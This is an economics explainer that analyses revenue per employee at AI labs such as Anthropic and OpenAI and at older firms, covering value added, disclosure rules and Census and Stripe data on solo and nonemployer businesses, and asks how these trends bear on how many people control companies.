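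Few companies report value added, but an outsider can estimate it by adding staff costs and depreciation to operating profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Adding its $3.15 billion of staff costs gives value added of about $2.5 billion, before adding depreciation. Its revenue of $16.3 billion was more than six times that figure, compared with 1.25 times value added at the invented firm before it outsourced. Most of Anthropic's high revenue per employee reflects work and equipment that it buys from others.

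Revenue can rise while profit falls. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, more than in the whole first half of the year, but its operating result went from a $974 million profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss, as Rijo reports. It had spent $5 billion on short-term computing.

Value added can be misleading for companies that lose a lot of money. OpenAI's value added in 2025 was negative unless staff costs and depreciation made up more than $21 billion of its $34 billion of spending. A negative figure would not mean that its employees subtracted value from the economy, because much of the money went into developing future models. National statisticians treat such research as an investment, which adds to value added, while company accounts mostly treat it as a running cost.

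Value added per employee also leaves the outsourcing problem half solved, as the invented firm showed, and makes the price problem slightly worse. To deal with outsourcing, economists can count labor along the whole supply chain. They add a firm's own workers to the workers its suppliers need to fill its orders, then the workers those suppliers' suppliers need, and so on. For whole industries the sum is

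total labor per dollar of final sales = l + lA + lA² + … = l(I − A)⁻¹

Here l lists the workers each industry directly employs per dollar of its output, and A is a table of what each industry buys from every other per dollar of output. Each further term adds the workers one step further back in the supply chain.

In the invented example, this count stays at 400 when the firm moves 200 jobs to the contractor. If AI systems took over those 200 jobs instead, it would fall to 200 plus a small number of people who make chips and run data centers. No correction is more useful for the question of control, because this count distinguishes a company that has moved its workers off the payroll from one that has stopped needing them.

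It is also the hardest to carry out. The necessary tables usually come out some years late, and statistical offices publish them by industry, so the calculation would assign an AI lab the average labor content of all software or information companies. Few researchers have data on sales between individual firms. Like plain headcount, the figure would stay at 400 if one investor bought both the firm and its contractor.

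### What companies must disclose

Companies listed in the United States must report how many people they employ if the number is material to understanding the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission kept this requirement when it rewrote its disclosure rules in 2020. The rule does not define "employee", so some companies report full-time equivalents and others report headcount. It also does not require companies to count contractors, although a group of large investors asked for that in 2017.

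A newer accounting standard may be more useful. For financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, listed American companies must show in the notes to their accounts how much of each main category of expense went on employee compensation, purchases of inventory and depreciation. Outsiders can then estimate value added for many more companies. At present, it can be unclear even what type of cost a company is reporting. The Information reported that some AI startups book part of the cost of running their models as marketing, which raises their reported gross margins.

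Britain requires both private and listed companies to state their average number of employees in their accounts, and larger companies must also state what they spend on wages, social security and pensions. Small companies can leave revenue out of their published accounts, so revenue per employee can't be calculated for many of them even though their headcount is public. The European Union's sustainability reporting standards, adopted in 2023, also include disclosures on contractors and agency workers, but the EU has since sharply reduced the number of companies they cover.

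Most private companies in the United States don't have to publish their headcount. Those with at least 100 employees report it to the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, which keeps the individual reports confidential. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, counts 999 SEC filings in which other companies mentioned Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026. Anthropic itself filed none in that period. It first published its headcount in a securities filing in October, when it applied to sell shares to the public.

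Researchers have to fill such gaps with estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies, compiles staff counts for Anthropic and OpenAI from company statements and press reports. When the latest count is older than the latest revenue figure, Epoch assumes that staff numbers have kept growing at their average rate over the previous six months. A round of layoffs would not show up in the estimate until someone reported a new headcount.

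## How has revenue per employee changed, and what do AI companies show?

In 1955 General Motors (GM) became the first American company to earn more than $1 billion in annual profit. It had about 624,000 employees and sales of $12.4 billion, or roughly $20,000 per employee. Consumer prices have risen about twelvefold since then, so $20,000 in 1955 is worth about $240,000 in 2025 dollars. By 2024 GM's revenue per employee was $1.2 million, and it had about a quarter as many employees as in 1955.

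The table shows the same calculation for an oil company and four technology companies, based on annual reports and listing documents. Each technology company's earlier row dates from around the time it listed on the stock market. Nvidia's financial years end in January, so its rows cover the years to January 1999 and January 2026.

| Company | Year | Revenue at the time | Employees | Revenue per employee in 2025 dollars |
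|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 1955 | $12.4 billion | 624,000 | $0.24 million |
| General Motors | 2024 | $187 billion | 162,000 | $1.2 million |
| Exxon | 1980 | $103 billion | 177,000 | $2.3 million |
| ExxonMobil | 2024 | $339 billion | 61,000 | $5.7 million |
| Apple | 1980 | $118 million | about 1,000 | $0.5 million |
| Apple | 2025 | $416 billion | 166,000 | $2.5 million |
| Google | 2003 | $1.5 billion | 1,628 | $1.6 million |
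| Alphabet (Google) | 2025 | $403 billion | 191,000 | $2.1 million |
| Facebook | 2011 | $3.7 billion | 3,200 | $1.7 million |
| Meta (Facebook) | 2025 | $201 billion | 79,000 | $2.5 million |
| Nvidia | 1998 | $158 million | about 250 | $1.2 million |
| Nvidia | 2025 | $216 billion | 42,000 | $5.1 million |

Some of GM's fivefold increase in revenue per employee comes from outsourcing. GM used to make many of its own parts, but in 1999 it spun off its parts division, Delphi, which had about 200,000 employees. GM still depends on parts workers, but most of them now work for other companies.

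ExxonMobil is the most useful comparison for AI companies because it shows that very high revenue per employee is not new. In 2022 it took in about $7.1 million per employee in 2025 dollars, more than Nvidia in its latest financial year and more than the $6.6 million that Anthropic reported for the 12 months to September 2026. ExxonMobil's figure had been about $3.1 million in 2020, during the pandemic. The company cut its staff by 14 percent between those years, but most of the increase came from higher oil prices.

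Google and Facebook already had high revenue per employee when they went public, and it has grown only modestly since. Google's rose by about a third in 22 years, while its headcount grew more than a hundredfold. Nvidia's revenue per employee was about $1.1 million in the year to January 2023, slightly less than when it went public 24 years earlier. It then more than quadrupled in three years as demand for AI chips surged.

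### Instagram and WhatsApp

Instagram and WhatsApp, two famous examples of tiny companies, don't belong in the table because the figures people quote for them are acquisition prices, not revenue. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in April 2012, or about $77 million per employee. WhatsApp had 55 employees when Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for it in February 2014, or about $345 million per employee. Its revenue in 2013 was $10.2 million, or about $185,000 per employee. That is $256,000 in 2025 dollars, slightly above General Motors' revenue per employee in 1955.

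A price per employee reflects what a buyer expects to earn from a company, or what it will pay to stop a rival from getting it. The two sales still show that a few dozen people can run a service with hundreds of millions of users. They also moved control of both services to Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg held most of the votes, and this required no change in headcount.

### Epoch AI's comparison

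Epoch AI compared OpenAI and Anthropic with listed technology companies and concluded that both have remarkably high revenue per employee. It chose the listed companies from the software and services, semiconductor and hardware firms in the Forbes Global 2000, a ranking of large public companies. Its chart shows Nvidia, Google, Apple and Meta, with figures from their annual filings and IPO prospectuses. Epoch warns that the ratio depends heavily on the sector; an oil company on the same chart would have made OpenAI and Anthropic look less exceptional.

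Revenue per employee depends on the data used, even for a company with audited accounts. Nvidia's is $5.1 million when calculated from its own filing and $4.4 million when calculated from the Forbes figures. Forbes may have used older sales, since Nvidia's revenue for the 12 months to October 2025 was about $187 billion, or $4.5 million per employee with a headcount of 42,000. For a company growing this fast, moving the period by one quarter can change the ratio by more than a tenth.

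The comparison's main weakness, which Epoch acknowledges, is that it has to extrapolate recent staff counts for the two laboratories. Some adjustment is necessary because Anthropic's staff grew by an average of 8 or 9 percent a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026. At that pace, a headcount that is six months old is almost 40 percent too low, and revenue per employee calculated from it is more than 60 percent too high. But the method assumes that the laboratories are still growing, so Epoch's latest staff estimates aren't evidence that they are.

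### The laboratories are hiring

Direct counts show very fast growth at both companies. Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 later that year, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. By November 2024 Anthropic had about 950 people, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had deliberately slowed hiring because "talent density beats talent mass," Contrary Research reports. But its workforce grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported by EconoTimes.

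OpenAI's recent headcount is less certain. Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026) says the company had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. The article carried a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report, which cited two people with knowledge of the plan. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a count since. In August, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026) counted 749 open jobs at the company.

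Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the 12 months to September 2025 to $6.6 million in the following 12 months. Its revenue in the second period was about $35 billion, which would have required about 25,000 employees at the earlier ratio. That is nearly 20,000 more than it had. Because Anthropic never hired those additional people, they had no jobs or say in the company to lose.

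The latest annualized figures are higher still. Anthropic had a revenue run rate of about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), or more than $15 million for each person it employed a month earlier. That run rate is more than twice Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September.

OpenAI's revenue and headcount are both uncertain. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion in early October, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had put it, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November. Dividing that by the 4,500 employees of March gives about $11 million each, and dividing by the planned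 8,000 gives about $6 million. The $20 billion correction lowers the ratio by at least $2.5 million per employee, which is as much as Apple's total revenue per employee.

The revenue OpenAI has booked gives a lower figure. The company told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50 percent more than in the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Four such quarters would total $40 billion. The latest full-year figure is for 2025, when revenue was $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Dividing 2025 revenue by OpenAI's headcount in March 2026 gives about $2.9 million per employee.

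Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), an unsigned web page, notes that Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue passed $30 billion, while Anthropic reached a similar scale with roughly 5,000. Google's annual report for 2011 supports the first number. But after adjusting for inflation, Google reached $35 billion of revenue in 2009, when it had 19,835 employees. On that basis, Google had nearly four times Anthropic's staff instead of more than six times, which is still a big difference. Google was itself unusually lean compared with older companies.

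Another unsigned page, ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, argues that the link between revenue and headcount is breaking, and that Anthropic has 5,000 people "because that is what it needs." The first claim has some support, but the second is hard to reconcile with the fact that Anthropic has been growing its workforce by a twelfth every month.

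### Small companies, and lists of them

The highest ratios often come from companies with a few dozen employees, but the evidence for these is much weaker because most of the companies are private and publish no accounts. The table shows figures for three that are often listed among them: Midjourney, which makes an image generator; Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor; and Lovable, a Swedish company whose software builds apps from written descriptions.

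| Company | Date | Employees | Revenue per employee | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | undated | 49 | $4.1 million | a job site |
| Midjourney | undated | 40 | $12.5 million | a newsletter |
| Anysphere | probably early 2025 | 30 | $3.3 million | a job site |
| Anysphere | November 2025 | over 300 | about $3.3 million | company announcement, annualized revenue |
| Lovable | July 2025 | 45 | $2.2 million | company announcement, ARR |

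The job site Jobright's *AI's Most Efficient Innovators* and the newsletter 42neurons' *AI startup revenue per employee* give figures for Midjourney's revenue per employee that differ by a factor of three. This is mainly because Jobright's figures imply revenue of about $200 million and 42neurons gives $500 million. They may have used revenue from different years. Without published accounts, nobody outside the company can tell which figure is closer.

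Anysphere's revenue and headcount both grew about tenfold between its two rows in the table, so its revenue per employee hardly changed. Jobright's figures imply revenue of about $100 million, which was Anysphere's annual recurring revenue in January 2025. Ten months later, Anysphere announced more than $1 billion of annualized revenue and more than 300 staff. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) still put its revenue per employee at $3.3 million in February 2026. The tiny team of early 2025 was a stage in the company's growth, so it would have been a mistake to assume that such a company could stay that size.

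Tunguz compares ARR per employee of $3.3 million at Cursor and $2 million at the presentation software company Gamma with the $100,000 that was standard for software startups five years earlier. The comparison probably overstates the change, because it sets two of the most successful AI startups against an ordinary startup of the past. The list by 42neurons has a similar problem. Its median company takes in $1.8 million per employee, but it covers companies with 4 to 50 employees that had enough revenue to attract attention, so it leaves out startups of that size with no revenue.

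Rankings can also be plainly wrong. In November 2025, TRG Datacenters circulated a ranking of nine AI companies that listed Anthropic with $87 million in revenue and 1,300 employees, or about $66,900 per employee. *AI firms set new highs for revenue per employee & efficiency* (Hipolito, 2025) reported these numbers. DirectIndustry's *On ChatGPT’s Anniversary, New Data Reveals AI Companies Are the Most Productive* printed the whole table and attributed Anthropic's "lower revenue density" partly to its focus on safety research.

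Anthropic's filing later showed revenue of $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 alone. Its revenue per employee for the 12 months to September 2025 was about 21 times the ranking's figure. The $87 million looks like the company's annualized revenue from around the start of 2024, which TRG seems to have divided by a much later headcount. The safety explanation is therefore based on an incorrect figure.

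The top of the ranking has similar problems. "Copilot" is first, with 94 employees and $400 million of revenue, but it is a family of Microsoft products and has no payroll of its own. Google DeepMind is seventh, with 6,000 employees and $506 million of revenue, but it is a research division whose models go into products that other parts of Google sell. Dividing its separately reported revenue by its staff therefore gives almost no information about how much Google earns from their work.

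### The seven largest technology firms and the Russell 2000

A more widely quoted comparison, from Duprey's *Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?*, covers established companies. Revenue per employee at the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) rose 20 percent between the start of 2023 and mid-2026, to about $270,000. In the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies, it fell 14 percent to $122,000. Duprey also gives a figure of about $195,000 for the other 493 companies in the S&P 500.

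The original analysis is *Still waiting for AI to trickle down* (2026), a June 8 note by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. It has two charts based on Bloomberg data, one of revenue per employee and one of profit margins, with a few sentences of comment. Slok writes that revenue per employee is rising for the seven and falling for small companies but doesn't quantify either change, so Duprey may have read the figures off the chart.

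Apollo's chart probably shows quarterly revenue, since $270,000 per employee is almost certainly not a yearly figure. According to their annual reports, the seven companies together had revenue of about $2.33 trillion and 2.42 million employees in their 2025 financial years. That is $964,000 per employee, or $241,000 per quarter. Comparing the $270,000 with yearly figures for OpenAI or Anthropic therefore exaggerates the two laboratories' lead about fourfold.

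The annual reports also show a larger increase than Apollo's 20 percent. In their 2022 financial years the seven had revenue of about $685,000 per employee, so the ratio rose by 41 percent in three years, or about 28 percent after inflation. Part of the gap may be seasonal, because a quarterly series that starts with Christmas sales and ends in the spring understates growth. Nearly all of the increase came from higher revenue. Duprey attributes some of it to layoffs, and several of the companies did make large cuts, but the seven together had about 2.5 percent more employees in 2025 than in 2022. Amazon employs about two-thirds of the total, so its warehouses affect the group's ratio far more than Nvidia does.

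The comparison between the two groups is also biased. Investors gave the Magnificent Seven their name in 2023 because their shares had done so well, and a group picked for its success will usually look good beside an index of other companies. The Russell 2000, meanwhile, drops companies that outgrow it whenever its managers revise the list. Slok blames high interest rates for hurting companies with weaker credit, and sees no sign yet that AI is raising revenue or margins outside the seven. These charts can't show whether AI explains the increase within the seven.

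### Staff and control

The companies at the center of the AI boom have so far grown by hiring, but their revenue has grown faster than their staff. Some established firms have cut staff instead. The payments company Block announced in February 2026 that it would go from 10,000 employees to 6,000. By Tunguz's calculation, this raised its revenue per employee by 67 percent, from $2.4 million to $4 million. The ratio rose as soon as the cuts were counted, before anyone could know whether 6,000 people were enough to run the company.

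These revenue-per-employee figures do not show who controls a company. In November 2023, OpenAI had about 770 employees and annualized revenue of well over $1 million per employee. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The staff could defeat the board even though revenue per employee was high, and the high ratio may even have helped them, since each employee was hard to replace.

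Small groups of workers at companies with huge payrolls have had similar power when they held critical jobs. In 1998 a strike by about 9,200 people at two GM parts plants in Flint, Michigan, less than 2 percent of the company's workforce, stopped nearly all of its North American assembly for weeks. GM's revenue per employee in the years before did not show that so few people could do this.

Formal control of Anthropic does not depend on how many people it employs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters. The share is held by a company whose initial members are the seven cofounders. A separate trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely, and notes that the founders and employees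 together can overrule the trust.

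## Are companies with one person or almost no staff becoming more common?

The number of American businesses without employees rose every year from 1997 to 2023 except 2008, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year*. In 2023, 30.4 million of these businesses took in nearly $1.8 trillion, according to the bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Resources, Data Tools, Website for Small Businesses* (2026). That is an average of less than $60,000 each, before expenses. Most belong to one self-employed person, and for some owners the business is a side job.

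Nonemployers, or businesses without employees, make up more than four-fifths of American businesses but took in only about 3.5 percent of all business receipts in 2023. Total receipts that year were $50.0 trillion, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Data About Characteristics of Employer and Nonemployer Business* (2025).

### How the Census Bureau counts them

The U.S. Census Bureau identifies businesses without employees from income tax returns, rather than by asking owners whether they work alone. According to its *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology*, it selects businesses whose records show no payroll, then removes branches of large companies that it had failed to link to their parent. It also removes businesses with receipts under $1,000, which may be hobbies, though the minimum in construction is $1. Businesses whose receipts exceed a maximum for their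 industry are removed too, on the assumption that they must have staff. The maximum can be higher for investors and entertainers than for restaurants, because a singer can earn far more than a restaurant owner without hiring anyone.

The Census Bureau published its 2023 nonemployer figures in May 2025 and does not seem to have published any for 2024 since. In September 2026 it did release 2024 data on businesses with employees (U.S. Census Bureau, *Census Bureau Releases New Annual Integrated Economic Survey Data*, 2026). The 2024 nonemployer figures may be late because the Commerce Department has banned the Bureau's method of keeping individual receipts confidential, which was to add random noise to them. The latest official count therefore predates AI agents that could run much of a business.

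Generative AI can't explain most of the long-run growth. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) lists 15.4 million businesses without employees in 1997 and 29.8 million in 2022, an increase of about 2.7 percent a year. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, the number rose by only 2.1 percent. Taxi and limousine services added nearly 122,000 businesses that year, a fifth of the total increase. Many of the owners drive for companies such as Uber. These drivers run a business for tax purposes, but the company usually sets the fare and can remove them from the app.

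### The jump in 2022

The number of nonemployers (businesses with no paid employees) with receipts of $1 million or more rose from 57,222 in 2021 to 116,803 in 2022. Lauderdale, in *Million-dollar, one-person businesses double in 2022*, treats this as real growth and attributes it partly to AI and automation. But ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, far too late to have contributed much to that year's increase.

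Most of the rise probably comes from a change in method. For 2022 the Bureau raised its maximum receipts, the cutoffs above which it assumes that a business has staff. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), a post by economists at the payments company Stripe, explains that the Bureau had noticed people with substantial revenue who did not seem to be hiring. A consultant with $1.2 million of receipts and no staff could have counted as an employer in 2021 and as a nonemployer in 2022 without changing anything about the business.

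Lauderdale's breakdown shows where the increase occurred.

| Yearly receipts | 2021 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $2.49 million | 53,460 | 104,525 | +96% |
| $2.5 million to $4.99 million | 3,593 | 11,314 | +215% |
| $5 million or more | 769 | 965 | +25% |

(The 2021 column adds up to 57,822, so 57,222 may be a misprint.)

Earlier data give a rough idea of how much of this growth is real. Entrepreneur magazine reported 35,584 nonemployers in the lowest of these three classes in 2015, up 33 percent from 2011, or about 7 percent a year. The class grew at about the same pace from 2015 to 2021, and one more year at that rate would have brought it to about 57,000. The published figure for 2022 was about 47,000 higher, so more than nine-tenths of that year's increase was above trend. High inflation pushed some businesses over the $1 million line, but it could not have nearly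 doubled the number in a year.

The old figures were therefore too low, and many of the million-dollar solo businesses that seemed to appear in 2022 had probably existed for years. The new figures may be too high, because a firm can lease all its workers from a professional employer organization, which puts them on its own payroll. The firm then has no payroll and can be counted as a nonemployer, even if 50 people work there. The Bureau cannot reliably identify these firms, so it relies on the receipts cutoffs to remove them, and raising the cutoffs probably let more of them in.

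The Bureau advises against treating these data as a time series because it does not revise old figures when its methods change. This matters much more for million-dollar businesses than for the total, which grew by 4.9 percent in 2021 and 4.7 percent in 2022, with no visible break. Even under the old, stricter cutoffs, there were more than 57,000 million-dollar businesses in 2021, so they are not as new as the headline of International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) makes them sound.

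### Evidence since 2024

More recent evidence comes from applications for an Employer Identification Number. A business needs this tax number to hire anyone, and often to borrow or buy insurance in its own name, which is why many people who work alone also apply. The Census Bureau uses a statistical model to flag applicants likely to hire within two years. Researchers generally treat the rest as solo businesses.

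Solo business applications rose more than 20 percent between early 2025 and mid-2026, while applications from businesses likely to hire stayed largely flat, according to a Nasdaq study covered in Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026). Nearly half of the growth came from industries that use a lot of AI, such as technology and finance. But some of it came from tax changes that pushed Etsy and eBay sellers to register as businesses. These sellers already ran their shops, so their registrations did not put new people in control of businesses.

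The flat trend for employers is also less certain than it looks. Fortune (2026) cites a Bank of America Institute report showing that business applications from likely employers rose 15.1 percent in the year to January 2026, though applications with explicit hiring plans fell 4.4 percent. Nearly a third of the nonemployers in a 2025 Federal Reserve survey planned to add employees within 12 months (Fed Small Business, *2026 chartbook on nonemployer firms*, 2026), though far fewer will probably do so.

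There is fairly good evidence that the businesses behind the surge are real rather than fraudulent. During the pandemic, a federal loan program gave people a reason to register businesses that did nothing, but Tedeschi and colleagues point out that no comparable subsidy exists now. They also note that registrations have risen since 2017 by about 40 percent in Australia, 70 percent in Finland and 80 percent in France. These increases are much weaker evidence of an AI effect, because 2017 is too early for AI to explain the start of the rise.

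Liya Palagashvili, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, tested the link to AI more directly in a 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Rise of Independent Work*. In a 2026 interview with the Hoover Institution, she started from Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because buying every service on the market is costly. A consultant used to need a firm that employed researchers, copy editors and people to make slides. If AI can do that work, the consultant can leave and work alone.

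Palagashvili used a Census survey of AI use to divide industries into high-adoption and low-adoption groups. Solo applications in the two groups moved roughly in parallel from 2015 and began to diverge in 2024. She then looked for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of 60,000 households in which self-employed people report whether they have paid employees.

| What she measured | More exposed to AI | Less exposed to AI |
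|---|---|---|
| Solo business applications by industry, early 2024 to early 2026 | +26.8% | about flat |
| Self-employed people without staff, by industry, after 2024 | +7.9% | −2.1% |
| Self-employed people without staff, ten most and ten least exposed occupations, against the 2022–2023 average | +20% | about flat |

The household survey counts people instead of filings, so the divergence is unlikely to be just an effect of tax paperwork. But Palagashvili says she can't establish AI as the main cause. Steven Davis, the economist who interviewed her, pointed out that many of the industries most exposed to AI are also ones where remote work spread, and remote work had already made freelancing easier. The comparison also covers only 20 occupations, some of which may include few self-employed people in a survey of that size.

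Some of the new solo workers may not have chosen to work alone. Palagashvili is now studying whether young people who can't find a first job are starting businesses instead. A software developer who loses a job may also end up selling the same work to the same company as a contractor. The developer would then count as self-employed, but may make hardly any more of the decisions than before. The paper does not estimate how many businesses AI has added across the economy.

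The average new company with employees has also become smaller. According to J.P. Eggers, a New York University professor interviewed in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026), companies less than a year old averaged seven to nine people fifteen or twenty years ago and three or four recently. Most of that decline came before generative AI, and Nolan attributes part of it to the growing use of outside contractors.

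### Solo founders on Stripe

Stripe has newer data than the Census Bureau, but it covers only Stripe's own customers. Stripe's Atlas service helps founders incorporate. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that people without cofounders set up 63 percent of the C corporations Atlas had formed so far in the second quarter of 2026. Venture investors usually want companies to be C corporations.

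A solo founder can still hire staff. Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025), based on a different set of startups, reports that solo founders started 36.3 percent of companies in the first half of 2025, up from 23.7 percent in 2019. These solo founders made their first hire after a median of 399 days, compared with 480 for founding teams. The rise in solo founding therefore shows a change in who starts companies, but it is poor evidence of how many people work in them. It could leave fewer people in control, because a company that would once have had two or three founders now has one, unless people start enough extra companies to make up the difference.

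Revenue is becoming more unequal among these founders. Carey reports that in 2025, solo founders in the top tenth made 61 times as much in their first six months as the median solo founder, up from about 34 times four years earlier. Most of the increase came between 2024 and 2025, when the median fell by 23 percent and revenue at the top rose by 19 percent. Those changes imply a ratio of about 39 in 2024.

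The median can fall without any founder earning less if AI allows many people with weaker ideas to start companies. Even so, the lower median means that a count of founders is becoming a worse guide to who controls the revenue. Suppose nine founders each take in $1 and a tenth takes in $34. The effective number of controllers (N), calculated from revenue, is 1.6. If the tenth takes in $61 instead, N falls to 1.3, though ten people still run businesses.

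Tedeschi and colleagues also found that the number of one-person businesses earning over $1 million on Stripe more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Is Making One-Person Million-Dollar Companies More Common* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that there are now thousands of these businesses and that the number earning over $10 million has nearly tripled.

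The doubling is best treated as a rough estimate until it is clear how Stripe identified businesses with only one person. Tedeschi and colleagues write that Stripe cannot distinguish solo businesses from employers among its sign-ups, and neither The AI Daily Brief nor The Asia Business Daily explains how Stripe separated them for the million-dollar count. As a payments company, Stripe has records of what customers pay a business, but the business may run its payroll through another company. Stripe could ask the businesses or match their names to other data, but either method would miss some staff.

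Stripe's own growth also inflates the count. Stripe reports that businesses on its platform took in $1.9 trillion in 2025, up from about $1 trillion in 2023. With total revenue nearly doubled, many more businesses should pass any fixed revenue threshold, even if solo firms are no more common than before.

Tedeschi and colleagues found that businesses that joined Stripe in 2025 were about 30 percent more likely to reach $1 million in cumulative revenue within a year than those that joined in 2023, and about three times as likely as those that joined in 2019. Businesses are growing faster, but these figures include businesses with staff.

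### Contractors behind solo businesses

Solo businesses can avoid hiring employees by using contractors, just as larger firms can shrink their headcount by outsourcing. Bowen (2026), in *Not So Solo*, estimates that American nonemployers pay contractors about $72 billion a year (plausible range $66 billion to $81 billion). Bowen is an economist at the payroll company Gusto and used its customers' records. Among the solo owners in those records, 43.5 percent paid at least one contractor in 2025, and 13 percent of those who used contractors had ten or more.

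To get a national figure, Bowen sorted the 30.4 million nonemployers into the Census Bureau's 11 revenue classes. For each class, he multiplied the number of businesses by their typical revenue, by 43.5 percent and by the median share of revenue that Gusto's customers in that class spent on contractors. He then added up the results.

The 43.5 percent is probably too high for the country as a whole, because people who sign up with a payroll company are more likely to have someone to pay than a typical taxi driver or piano teacher. Using the median share of revenue spent on contractors pushes the estimate down. Among owners with contractors, the median is about 10 percent, which gives little weight to the roughly one quarter who spend more than 25 percent. The two errors may partly cancel out, but the published range probably understates the uncertainty.

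Even taken at face value, $72 billion is only about 4 percent of nonemployers' receipts. Bowen equates it to 1.1 million full-time salaries, or fewer than one for every 25 nonemployers. So in most of the businesses counted, one person probably does nearly all the work. The million-dollar firms are likely to rely more on contractors, since they have more work to hand out.

In some industries, contractors do the core work. Sales agents make up 64 percent of the contractors who work for Gusto's solo customers in real estate, and clinicians make up 46 percent of those in health care. If the clinicians at a "solo" clinic refuse to follow a new policy, the owner has the same problem as an employer whose staff refuse.

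### The one-person company worth $1 billion

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a group of technology executives were betting on when the first one-person company worth $1 billion would appear. None seems to have appeared by early December 2026, at least among companies that sell something. (Taken literally, the milestone is probably old. A billionaire's holding company can own a fortune and employ nobody.)

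The best-known candidates for a one-person company worth $1 billion fall well short of that value or have more than one person. Maor Shlomo was the sole founder of Base44, whose software builds apps from written descriptions. Wix, a website-building company, bought Base44 for $80 million in June 2025, a few months after Base44 launched. By then Base44 had eight employees, according to TechCrunch. Ben Broca, whose company sells AI tools to entrepreneurs, says he has raised $30 million from investors, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Broca is the company's only staff member and expected about $10 million of revenue in 2026, so a $1 billion valuation would be about 100 times its sales.

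Medvi, a telehealth company that sells weight-loss drugs, has come closest by sales. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that it was on course to sell $1.8 billion that year with a staff of two, the founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother. That figure is sales, not a valuation. Partner firms handle the doctors, prescriptions and pharmacy work, according to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs*. Many people therefore work on each order, but other companies employ nearly all of them.

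Some of the obstacles to running a company alone are mundane. Shlomo told Nolan that he set an alarm every two or three hours each night to check that Base44's servers were running. He eventually sold the company because he lacked the marketing skills to reach a global market. AI agents can already monitor servers and may soon do much of the marketing. A one-person company worth $1 billion is quite likely to appear at some point, but it would be better evidence of investors' expectations than of how widely control has spread.

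### Do solo firms put more people in control?

The 616,000 nonemployer businesses added in 2023 put fewer than 616,000 more people in control of a firm, because some people own several businesses and some drive for platforms that make most of the decisions.

Whether a rise in one-person companies spreads control among more people also depends on what the owners did before. Someone who used to employ four people and now uses AI instead was already in control, and the four former employees can no longer block the owner's decisions. *Business Owners and the Self-Employed* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, tracks owners of nonemployer businesses over time and measures how they move between self-employment and wage jobs. Such data could show how many new owners used to be employees, but not how much each one now decides.

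N rises much less than the count of owners, because solo firms are so small. Suppose nonemployers doubled their share of all business receipts from 3.5 to 7 percent and everyone else's receipts shrank in proportion. With receipts standing in for output, N for the whole economy would rise by only about 8 percent. In 2023 the solo firms' share moved the other way. Their number grew, but their receipts fell from about 6.8 to 6.4 percent of GDP. (Receipts are not value added, so these percentages are useful only for comparing one year with another.)

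Many new owners also depend on the same few suppliers. Dana Snyder, who has no technical background, used Replit's AI coding tools to build software that advises nonprofits on fundraising. She would have no engineers to maintain the product if Replit closed or sharply raised its prices. A company with a software team could continue for a while without AI, but a founder who has never written code may have to stop. Payment companies can also cut off a solo business's payments by closing its account.

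Suppliers have less power over solo owners while good alternatives exist. Broca was losing money on many customers because of what Anthropic charged to process their requests with Claude, so he switched to a free, open Chinese model. Solo owners who can switch like this have gained real control, while those whose software, customers and payments all run through one platform have gained much less. The Census Bureau counts both groups the same way.

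Solo firms that succeed may not stay independent for long. When Wix bought Base44, control of a fast-growing product passed from one founder to an established company. If large firms regularly buy the best solo businesses, the number of people who start companies could keep rising while large firms end up controlling most of the revenue.

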